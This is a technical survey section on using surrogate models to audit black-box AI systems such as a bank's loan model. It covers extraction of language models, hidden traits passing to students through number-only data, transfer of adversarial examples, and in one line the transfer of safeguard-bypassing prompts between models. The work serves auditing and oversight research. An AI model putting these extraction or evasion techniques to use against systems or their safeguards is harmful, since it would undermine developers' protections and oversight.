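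As a control, the team also trained a second student in the same way on a different teacher, then measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained on that teacher. An auditor could likewise fit one surrogate to the bank's decisions and another to a different lender's. If both match the bank's decisions equally well, the fidelity reflects what lenders have in common and is little evidence of this bank's particular faults.

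### Better students are not always closer copies

A student language model can also improve without becoming more like its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger models and tested them on 19 sets of tasks. Distillation raised the smallest models' average scores by about 10%. On some simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 94.5% of the time.

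However, the students that scored best were not the ones that agreed most with their teachers. The correlation between score and agreement was −0.63 on one of the arithmetic sets and too weak to distinguish from chance on most of the others. Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher by counting shared sequences of words, and found no significant relationship between this overlap and the student's score. A surrogate can thus reach the bank's decision by different reasoning, and an auditor who reads that reasoning may learn nothing about the bank's.

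*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) found a closer link between fidelity and performance when the student has little data. With a tenth of the training photographs, a student trained on the true labels got 35% of new photographs right, while a distilled student got 61%. Across several amounts of data, the distilled students gained most where their fidelity had risen most, although fidelity never reached 100%. Much of the gain came from the teacher's full probabilities, and students that saw only its top label lost part of it, which is a further drawback of text-only or label-only access.

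Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. In image networks, distillation made the student's activity more like the teacher's. In language models, the distilled students' activity was often less like the teacher's than that of students trained on ordinary text.

### A benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter target

The most direct evidence on copying whole language models comes from *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), which compared six extraction methods under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion. The methods used only the text the target generated. Most queries were real users' requests to chatbots, and the rest came from sets of test questions.

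SeqKD, the simplest method, trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's replies. QEDKS does the same but generates its own queries, including follow-ups to earlier replies. Model Leeching keeps only the answer from each reply. LoRD and SODA train the surrogate to prefer the target's replies to its own. GAD trains the surrogate against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the surrogate's replies from the target's.

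Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six standard tests. To measure fidelity, they used BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to compare the surrogate's and the target's replies to 3,000 new prompts. On their scale, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. They ran all six methods with 1,000 queries and also ran four of them with 100 and 10,000.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | Similarity, 1,000 | Similarity, 10,000 |
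|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| LoRD | – | 57.4% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
| GAD | – | 55.8% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

As the query budget grew, fidelity stayed level for QEDKS and fell for the other three methods. Fidelity also did not track capability. With 10,000 queries, SODA had the highest accuracy but less than half the similarity of QEDKS. With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching was almost as accurate as the best method but had the lowest similarity of all, presumably because it never learned how the target phrases a full reply.

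With 100 queries, four quite different methods all scored between 0.337 and 0.350, which suggests that most of the similarity existed before any training. Both models come from the same developer and series, so their replies probably resemble each other anyway. The benchmark has no score for the 8-billion-parameter model before training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.34, if any, came from the queries.

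The fall at 10,000 queries looks like a failure of training, so it doesn't prove that more answers make a worse copy. At that budget, 46% of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD surrogate's replies were repeats, compared with 12% at the smaller budgets. Liu and colleagues used the same main training settings at every budget, and tuning them for each one might improve the result. The image experiments, where fidelity rose steadily with the number of queries, give some reason to expect this. Still, an auditor can't assume that ten times the queries will produce a closer copy of a language model.

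### What a text-similarity score can miss

BERTScore matches each word fragment in one text with the most similar fragment in the other, using a language model's internal representations of the fragments in context, and averages the similarities. The score may not reflect whether two texts give the same decision. "The application should be approved" and "The application should not be approved" can score highly because they share nearly all their words, while a one-word "Rejected" and a polite letter of refusal can score poorly. As with other fidelity figures, the average also drops very little when the surrogate fails to reproduce a rare fault in the source.

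For an audit, agreement on decisions is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this in another part of the benchmark by counting how often other models chose the same option as the target, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 508 multiple-choice questions. Three surrogates, each built with 1,000 queries, agreed with the target 25%, 25% and 47% of the time. The model all three started from agreed 28% of the time before any training on the target's answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model of the same size and series as the starting model, agreed 70.5% of the time, although the team had not trained it on the target's answers.

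Here a public model used as a stand-in matched the target far better than any of the fitted surrogates. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the public model had learned to follow instructions and the surrogates' starting model had not. But an auditor would face the same choice, and should test the best available stand-in before using queries to fit a surrogate.

### Style and substance

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters found the imitators' replies about as good as ChatGPT's. But in more targeted tests, the imitators had barely closed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training replies did not cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much better than its factual knowledge.

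Since then, the open models used as starting points for copies have become far more capable. A surrogate may now be able to do most of the tasks before it is trained on any of the target's replies, so the weakness that Gudibande and colleagues found matters less to somebody who wants a useful model. It matters as much as ever to an auditor, who needs the copy to reproduce the target's particular behaviour. Model Leeching shows the opposite of the 2023 result, with good accuracy but little resemblance in style, so neither quality is evidence of the other.

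Copies of one narrow behaviour are more promising. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the way language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade other models' answers. They report that their best accuracies across several targets and datasets were 73.3% for scoring single answers, 87.0% for choosing the better of two and 71.6% for ranking a list. The targets themselves are not perfectly consistent. Preferences inferred from their scores matched their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average. Decisions on a standard loan form have a similarly limited range of outputs, so an auditor can reasonably hope to copy them about as accurately.

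### What a copy inherits beyond the answers

The comparisons so far have been between the surrogate's outputs and the target's on new inputs. An auditor may also hope that the surrogate picks up traits that the recorded answers do not show, such as a hidden preference, and surprisingly, it can.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than it had before this training. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (the general-purpose models from which developers make more specialised ones).

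A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those weights. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·d, where J holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. One small step of training to close this gap changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

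dᵀ · (η · Jᵀ · J · d) = η · ‖J·d‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student has a different base model, its weights have different roles, and the argument no longer applies.

The argument does not establish how large the effect will be, and later work found it fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and did not pass when the team trained all the weights. It passed in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

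How often the student showed the trait also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, the student did so in 50.4% of answers with the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none. An auditor who tests a surrogate with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait it shares with the target.

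There is also some evidence that traits can pass between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment about subjects such as the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan transferred from one model family to another. The training material was normal-looking text, which may contain faint hints of an opinion that any model can learn, whereas a list of numbers contains nothing that a different base model could interpret.

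For an auditor, the main practical difficulty is the base model. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the auditor can start the surrogate from that model and has some chance of reproducing a hidden trait. But the base of a closed commercial system is usually private. A surrogate built on a different base may match the target on every recorded answer and still lack the trait, so not finding the trait in the surrogate would be little evidence that the target lacks it. The surrogate will also have traits from its own base, which the auditor could mistake for the target's.

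### Abilities that the target has but does not show

A target may also have abilities that its developer has trained it not to use. Fine-tuning can often restore these abilities, so an auditor may want to know whether they are still there. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop showing an unwanted ability, which a little further training could restore. They then distilled the suppressed model by training a student with random starting weights on its outputs. The student learned the wanted behaviour, but the unwanted ability was much harder to restore in the student than in its teacher.

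Developers can use this to remove an ability through distillation instead of merely hiding it, but it seriously limits what auditors can learn from a surrogate. A surrogate trained on a target's refusals learns to refuse without acquiring the dangerous knowledge behind them, so fine-tuning it cannot show whether that knowledge would come back in the target. If the surrogate starts from a capable public model, the knowledge may come back because that model already had it, which is not evidence about the target. To find out, auditors would need fine-tuning access to the target itself.

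### Training one model to predict another

An auditor may not need a surrogate that behaves like the target if the surrogate can predict what the target will do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about a model's behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, and the first model predicted that behaviour better than the second did.

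Binder and colleagues conclude that the first model has access to information about itself that its recorded behaviour does not contain. If so, an auditor's predictor is at a disadvantage that more records may not remove. However, they found the first model's advantage only on simple tasks, not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, without special training, on questions about grammar and likely next words. They found no evidence that a model's answers reflected its own internal probabilities better than they reflected those of a very similar model. On these tasks, a close relative was as good a guide as the model itself. An auditor who knows the target's family should therefore try building the predictor on a member of that family, and can use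 held-back answers from the target to compare it with a predictor built on an unrelated base.

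## Whether a finding on one model holds for another

A model closely related to the target can be a useful surrogate, but it is hard to know which findings will also hold for the target. Two models can reject the same loan application for different reasons, and an input that exposes a fault in one may have no effect on the other. Researchers have studied the first problem in language models and the second mainly in image classifiers.

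### Three levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Five were open models (four sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1-8B). The researchers reached the other six (three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) only through interfaces that return output probabilities. The main task, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

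They measure agreement between two models at three levels:

- *Prediction fidelity* compares log-odds, which here measure how strongly a model prefers "true" to "false". It is the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds across all the questions.
- *Attribution fidelity* compares what the answers depend on. The researchers delete one segment of the prompt at a time, usually a sentence, and record how much the log-odds change. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes.
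- *Mechanistic fidelity* compares internal measurements, such as *attention*, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes at a given step. It requires open access to both models.

Suppose a loan model's log-odds of approval are 3.0 for a complete application and 1.2 without the sentence about a permanent job, so that sentence's attribution is 1.8. If the same sentence has an attribution of only 0.1 in a surrogate, the surrogate's approval depends on something else.

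A squared correlation of 1 means that one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The measure ignores scale. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ could exceed 30 in magnitude while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed below 10, so an auditor could not report the surrogate's figures as the target's even if the correlation were perfect.

The first two measures work on a closed model because log-odds, the difference between two raw scores, need only two output probabilities. The raw score of token t is z · u_t, where z is the list of numbers that the model has computed by its final layer and u_t the fixed weights for that token. This gives

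log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false)

The auditor can therefore use two output probabilities to measure the hidden state z along one direction. Comparing them before and after a deletion shows how far z moved along that direction, but not whether it moved in any other.

The interfaces returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model was nearly certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list, which made the log-odds unavailable. On BoolQ this affected between 0.2% and 9.4% of the scores, depending on the model. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out, so their BoolQ results under-represent the questions on which the closed models were most confident.

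### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was .718 and the median attribution fidelity was .451. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, prediction fidelity was almost the same, at .719, but attribution fidelity fell to .168. The drop was just as large between open models, which gave identical results on every run, so random variation does not explain it. An auditor may therefore be able to use a stand-in to identify important sentences, but has much less reason to trust it to identify important words.

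Attention was the most misleading sign of similarity between models. The open models' average attention patterns agreed at .904, but one model's attention predicted another model's attributions at only .002. If an open model attends strongly to an applicant's postcode, a closed model probably does too, but this shows almost nothing about whether the postcode raises or lowers the chance of approval. A more useful internal measurement was how far an open model's final state moved when a sentence was deleted from the passage. This explained .425 of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, but not their direction.

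Part of the difference between .718 and .451 comes from how the first figure is calculated. Suppose two models both have log-odds of about +5 when the correct answer is "true" and about −5 when it is "false", with independent random variation of typical size 3. Among the "true" questions alone, the two models' log-odds are unrelated. But across an equal mix of "true" and "false" questions, the squared correlation is .54, because both models usually get the answer right. An attribution subtracts one log-odds from another for the same question, so the +5 or −5 that the models share cancels out.

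Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each correct answer.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | .498 | .428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | .407 | .429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | .214 | .559 | 3 of 55 |
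| "False", and both models right | .197 | .508 | 2 of 55 |

Splitting the questions closes most of the gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity, and it reverses their order when both models are right. The results therefore don't show that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons. The practical warning still holds, since an attribution fidelity of around .45 leaves more than half of the variation in the target's attributions unexplained. Prediction fidelity is still an easy way to choose between stand-ins, because pairs of models that ranked high on one measure nearly always ranked high on the other, with a rank correlation of .94.

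Median attribution fidelity was only slightly higher for models within the same family (.489) than for models from different families (.439). For pairs of one open and one closed model, the case an auditor usually faces, the median was .404.

The researchers also changed the instructions at the start of the prompt, using 400 problems about whether one statement follows from another. Under ten alternative sets of instructions, the models' log-odds agreed at .480 on average, but the shifts that the new instructions caused agreed at only .092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the two figures were .840 and .095, so the same change affected them differently even though they come from the same company and gave very similar answers. Instructions optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. An auditor who finds wording that alters a stand-in's behaviour will probably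 have to test it on the target.

### When a stand-in finds the right sentence

An average can hide prompts on which a surrogate is reliable. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts using Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each question, they found the passage sentence whose deletion most weakened Qwen's answer, and measured *support* by the size of that effect. High support means that Qwen's answer depends heavily on one sentence.

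On the third of questions with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Picking a sentence at random from the high-support passages would identify GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking the one with the most words in common with the question would do so 63% of the time. Qwen's advantage on these questions is therefore 53 percentage points over chance but only 19 over word overlap, which requires no model.

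An auditor can measure support using only the surrogate, and so can sort thousands of prompts without querying the target. The same split worked for all six closed models, with match rates of 76% to 86% on Qwen's high-support questions and 43% to 53% on the others. Sorting by Qwen's confidence did not help. A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, for example when it can answer from its training alone.

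An especially important limit for an audit is that the method works mostly for "true" answers, which made up 82% to 86% of the high-support group. A passage often states in one sentence that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting parts of the passage cannot reveal. A loan refusal based on a missing document would raise the same problem.

The method also does little to explain mistakes that the target makes and the stand-in does not. When a closed model was wrong, the top sentences matched on 66% to 80% of high-support questions if Qwen made the same mistake, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen was right. An auditor who knows the correct answers can easily tell these two cases apart.

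The surrogates were all stand-in models, the tasks had short lists of possible answers, and the models are much older than today's leading systems. The study therefore does not show how well attributions carry over in free text or between current models, or how much an auditor would gain by fitting the surrogate. Fitted copies have their own problems with fidelity, but a surrogate fitted to the target's attributions might do better than one fitted only to its answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tries something close to this by building surrogates specifically to attribute a model's output to sentences, with GPT-4o mini among its targets. It also notes the basic difficulty that nobody has a definitive record of what a free-text output depended on.

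### Errors that transfer between image classifiers

An auditor who uses a surrogate only to propose probes needs the probes to work on the target, but doesn't need the surrogate to give the right reasons. The longest-studied case is the *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An *untargeted* example succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* example has to produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance.

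*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested untargeted adversarial examples, which are made to cause any mistake, and targeted ones, which are made to produce a chosen label. The tests used five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network caused another to make a mistake 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples nearly always produced the chosen label on the network used to make them, but did so on another network 0% to 4% of the time.

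The difference follows from how the networks divide up the space of possible images. Liu and colleagues took flat slices through this space and plotted the region around each photograph in which a network still gives the correct label. The boundaries of these regions lined up well across networks, so a large enough step out of one network's region usually leaves the others' too, which is enough for an untargeted example to transfer. Far from the original photograph, however, different networks gave different labels, and a targeted example transfers only if the other network also gives the chosen label. Each slice contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels could not be reached by moving within it.

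An auditor using a surrogate can more safely predict that a prompt will make the target language model say something false than predict which false thing it will say. This distinction disappears for a bank's model that only approves or rejects, because there is only one wrong answer.

Targeted examples were much more successful when the search for them used several networks at once. Liu and colleagues looked for alterations that raised the chosen label's average probability across four networks, then tested them on a fifth. That network gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which of the five they had left out of the search. An alteration that works on four networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them.

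The smallest changes that fooled the original network transferred poorly, and those that did transfer changed pixels by about 23 brightness levels out of 255 on average. An auditor should therefore prefer a probe that makes the surrogate fail by a wide margin to one that barely makes it fail.

### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what decides the success of a small alteration. A model's *loss* measures how wrong its answer is. Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the input. If the alteration can have a length of at most ε, the best one according to the surrogate goes straight along its gradient:

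δ = ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖

For a small step, the target's loss then rises by about

δ · g_T = ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖g_T‖ depends only on the target and measures how sensitive it is to small changes. The cosine is the share of the possible damage that the surrogate achieves. If it is 0.3, the alteration does 30% of the harm that an attacker with full access to the target could do with a change of the same size.

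In experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware, better-aligned surrogates produced more successful alterations. But Liu and colleagues had found that the gradients of their large networks were almost at right angles, which would suggest very little transfer. The two results are compatible because the formula applies to small alterations, or to models whose loss curves very little. Liu and colleagues made large alterations to photographs, and for changes that large, the shape of the decision boundary matters more than the gradient at the starting point.

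An auditor can't calculate the cosine directly without the target's gradient. If the target returns log-odds, though, the auditor can change the input slightly along the surrogate's gradient and measure how far the target's log-odds move. Comparing that movement with the effect of random changes of the same size would show whether the surrogate's gradients are useful, and would take a few queries per input.

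Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates generally worked better. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each kind of model, mostly by changing how heavily training penalised large weights. The complex version's loss tends to rise and fall sharply from one input to the next, so a search can get stuck on a small peak that the target doesn't have, created by the particular examples in the surrogate's training data. The simple version's loss is smoother, so the search has to make larger changes to the input, but those changes are more likely to work on other models.

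They measured this instability by training the same kind of surrogate on ten different samples of data and calculating how much the loss at a given input varied. An auditor can do the same without querying the target. The surrogates in the digit experiment also used no queries. They learned from 5,900 labelled images that the target had never seen, and cutting that number to a fifth made little difference.

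Later work on larger image models supports the explanation. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly a surrogate favoured simple functions and found that transfer was most effective when the preference was strongest. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that alterations made using surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples worked on a wider range of targets, apparently because these surrogates rely on more general features.

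These results favour a different surrogate from the one an auditor would choose for fidelity. A simple, smooth surrogate is good at finding weaknesses that many models share, but it will tend to miss a fault that only this target has, because it leaves out the sharp local detail needed to reproduce an isolated fault. An auditor could use a simple surrogate to look for common weaknesses and a more flexible one, fitted to the target's answers, to look for faults specific to the target.

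### What decides transfer between current detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran a much larger test. They trained 60 detectors to tell real face images from manipulated ones. The detectors covered every combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They altered 2,000 manipulated images so that each detector in turn would accept them as real, then tried the altered images on the other 59.

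They used two search methods. AutoAttack combines several standard searches. CW-EOT slightly rotates, shifts and blurs the image with random noise during the search, so the alteration still has to work after small changes. The table gives the average increase in success, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared one characteristic, with the others held fixed.

| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
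|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of earlier training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same set of manipulated images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, but the most important characteristic varied by search, so no single ranking of surrogates holds for every kind of probe. The large effect of earlier training is another reason to build the surrogate on the target's own base model, if that model is public and known.

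Both searches succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate detector they used, but on other detectors AutoAttack averaged 7% and CW-EOT 20%. Success on the surrogate was almost no guide to success on the target. When Mamede and colleagues instead counted an image as a success if any surrogate's version of it worked on the target, the average success rate was 64%, even without surrogates that had the target's design or its full set of manipulated images.

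An auditor would need many queries to reach that figure, because the pool supplied 60 or 80 versions of each image, depending on the target, and the auditor would not know in advance which would work. But the gap between 7% and 64% shows that an auditor can conclude little when probes from one surrogate fail. Dividing the same number of probes among several surrogates with different designs and training gives a fairer test.

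The detectors and photograph classifiers were all stand-ins, whereas Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, tested surrogates fitted to the target's labels. They found that agreement on ordinary inputs did not guarantee transfer. They compared a conventional target with a *spiking* network, which turns each image into random pulses and so can give different labels to the same image. With one extraction method, surrogates for pictures of clothing matched the conventional target on 81% of ordinary images and the spiking one on 79%, but targeted examples succeeded 54% of the time on the conventional target and only 22% on the spiking one.

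Most of the difference seems to come from the randomness of the labels. On handwritten digits, with another extraction method, Moshruba and Parsa sent each image to the spiking network five times and kept the most common label. Agreement on ordinary images stayed at 90%, but the success of targeted examples rose from 2% to 12%, about the same as for the conventional target. The total number of queries was unchanged, so the surrogate learned from at most a fifth as many different images. With a language model, an auditor may likewise get better probes by sending fewer prompts and repeating each one more often.

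Some prompts designed to get past one language model's safeguards also work on others, though success varies widely between models and methods.

### Checking a surrogate before relying on it

The check described here is for surrogates used as evidence. A surrogate that only proposes probes doesn't need it, because its hit rate on the target shows how good it is. The same is true of a surrogate that flags possible errors by an AI agent, provided that somebody examines each flag.

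Suppose an auditor wants to use a surrogate to identify which sentences in loan applications lead a bank's model to reject them. Checking whether the surrogate's findings hold for the bank's model takes six steps.

1. Write down the claim and choose a measure that matches it. Here that is how often the most influential sentence is the same for the surrogate and the bank's model. Agreement on decisions would not be enough, and neither would similar attention.
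2. Draw a sample of the inputs that the claim is about, and keep it out of the surrogate's training data. For a claim about rejected applicants with career breaks, the sample should contain such applicants and not applicants in general. If the auditor intends to rely only on prompts with high support, the sample should come from those.
3. Measure the target's agreement with itself by sending some inputs more than once. If it gives its most common answer 80% of the time, no surrogate can be expected to match its individual answers more often than that.
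4. Estimate a noise floor, the agreement that would remain if the surrogate's results had nothing to do with the content of the inputs. The auditor can do this by shuffling the surrogate's results among comparable inputs and measuring agreement again.
5. Try a simple baseline on the same sample, such as word overlap, a plain linear model or an existing public model.
6. Use the surrogate as evidence only if it clearly beats both the floor and the baseline, by a margin decided before seeing the results. Otherwise, use it only to propose probes.

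The floor for agreement between two models can be surprisingly high. On BoolQ, deleting the question moved most models away from whatever answer they had given, so two models could agree about that segment without agreeing about anything in the passage. Chlenski and colleagues measured the floor by shuffling attributions among segments with the same role and position, matching also on the correct answer and on both models' answers. Agreement was still .175 after shuffling, compared with .451 before. When they included only passage sentences, the floor fell to .017 and the observed agreement to .404. Despite the lower observed agreement, the second comparison is much better evidence that the models respond to the same content.

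The target's own variation turned out to matter less in that study. If ρ_S and ρ_T are the correlations between repeated runs of the surrogate and of the target, attribution fidelity can be at most

ρ_S · ρ_T

assuming that the random variation in the two models is independent. For GPT-4o the correlation between runs was .953. An open surrogate gives the same result every time, so the limit for that pair is also .953, and noise explains very little of the disagreement. The limit would be lower for a target with less stable answers.

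Checking attributions takes more queries than checking decisions, because each deletion needs its own query. The BoolQ prompts had an average of 8.4 segments, so measuring every attribution in 200 prompts would take about 1,900 queries. An observed match of 82% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a 63% baseline. With 50 prompts and about 470 queries, the margin would be 11 points. If the target returns only text, the auditor also has to estimate each probability from repeated replies, which could take many times more queries.

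The check also goes out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical attributions in five repeat runs, but they correlated at only .925 with those Chlenski and colleagues had collected about two months earlier, because the model behind the interface had changed. An auditor should resend part of the sample shortly before reporting, and repeat the whole check if the answers have changed.

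## Trial audits that measure a known quantity with fewer queries

Checking a surrogate can take as many queries as the audit itself, so researchers have looked for ways to get reliable estimates from an audit even when the surrogate is poor. In the trials described here, the auditor knows in advance what to measure, such as a gap between groups or an error rate. The researchers also know the true value, so they can count how many queries a method needs to get close to it.

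### Bounding a fairness gap with two surrogates

BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing), the method introduced in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapts Yan and Zhang's search for extreme surrogates to language models that score text. It measures a different gap from theirs. For a hate-speech classifier, the *AUC* is the chance that a random hateful comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The audit asks how much the AUC differs between comments about two groups:

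gap = AUC(group 0) − AUC(group 1)

If the classifier has an AUC of 0.90 for one group and 0.76 for the other, the gap is 0.14. The AUC does not depend on the score at which a website removes a comment, so an outside auditor can measure the gap even without knowing that score. However, the auditor must already have the correct label and the group for every comment in the pool.

An audit with BAFA runs as follows.

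1. Query the target on one text for each combination of group and correct label, and record the scores.
2. Fit two surrogates, both small language models of the BERT type. Each has to match every recorded score to within 0.01. Subject to that, train one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Take the two surrogates' gaps as the upper and lower bounds on the target's gap, and the midpoint as the estimate.
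4. Stop if the bounds are close enough together. Otherwise, score the texts not yet queried on both surrogates and send the target the 16 on which they disagree most, with some adjustment to keep the groups and labels in proportion. Then go back to step 2.

As with controversial stimuli, the target's answer is evidence against at least one of the two surrogates, which further limits how large the gap can be for the next pair.

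The BAFA team tried this on two targets, with a pool of about 50,000 texts for each. The first was a hate-speech classifier they trained on data with deliberately flipped labels, mainly on comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which read short biographies and gave a confidence score for each of 28 occupations. The audit compared how well the model's scores for "professor" worked for men and for women, where the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045.

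The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs first fell below a limit, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. *Stratified sampling* draws texts at random while keeping the groups in proportion, and calculates the gap directly from the target's scores. The column between stratified sampling and BAFA gives the results when the team kept BAFA's bounds but chose the queries by stratified sampling.

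| Target | Error limit | BAFA | BAFA's bounds, stratified queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 (98–190) | 457 (320–594) | 5,956 (1,268–7,652) |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 (58–102) | 137 (102–172) | 452 (164–676) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 (248–432) | 512 (380–644) | 1,748 (564–3,060) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 (108–188) | 210 (158–262) | 212 (4–324) |

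The largest saving is a factor of 41, from 5,956 queries to 144. However, the figure for stratified sampling is very uncertain, and the factor ranges from about 9 to 53 across its confidence interval. At the looser limit, the saving on the hate-speech classifier falls to a factor of 5.7.

The looser limit is a weak test on GPT-4.1-mini because the true gap is below 0.05, so an auditor could meet it by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries. Over about the first hundred queries, BAFA had a higher average error than stratified sampling on this model (0.098 against 0.058). By 250 queries, its error was lower (0.022 against 0.043).

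Most of the saving at the stricter limit came from the bounds rather than the choice of queries. On the hate-speech classifier, adding the bounds cut queries from 5,956 to 457, a factor of 13, and choosing queries by disagreement cut them by a further factor of 3. The estimate is the midpoint between two surrogates' gaps, so BAFA uses surrogates as evidence, and its result is only as reliable as the bounds.

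BAFA chooses its queries by ranking texts on how much its two surrogates disagree about them, so neither surrogate has to be a good copy of the target. Making a good copy would have taken 500 to 750 queries, the number that plain imitation of the target needed.

### Whether the bounds can be trusted

The query counts in the table depend on knowing the true gap. A real auditor does not know it and has to decide when to stop from the distance between the bounds. The team did not use that stopping rule in the trials. When they compared settings, two versions of the disagreement method ended with intervals that were 0.17 and 0.18 wide on average, although their midpoints were off by only about 0.025. An auditor waiting for a margin of ±0.02 would probably have kept querying long after the estimate was good enough.

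An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. Yan and Zhang's guarantee holds only if the target belongs to the family of models that the auditor searches. The hate-speech classifier is a BERT model, so it is at least close to BAFA's surrogates, while GPT-4.1-mini is a far larger model of another design. When the team checked the bounds after each round of queries, they contained the true gap 95.4% of the time for the hate-speech classifier but only 33.3% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. A variant of BAFA that also used a statistical model to choose queries did slightly better, at 99.9% and 37.0%.

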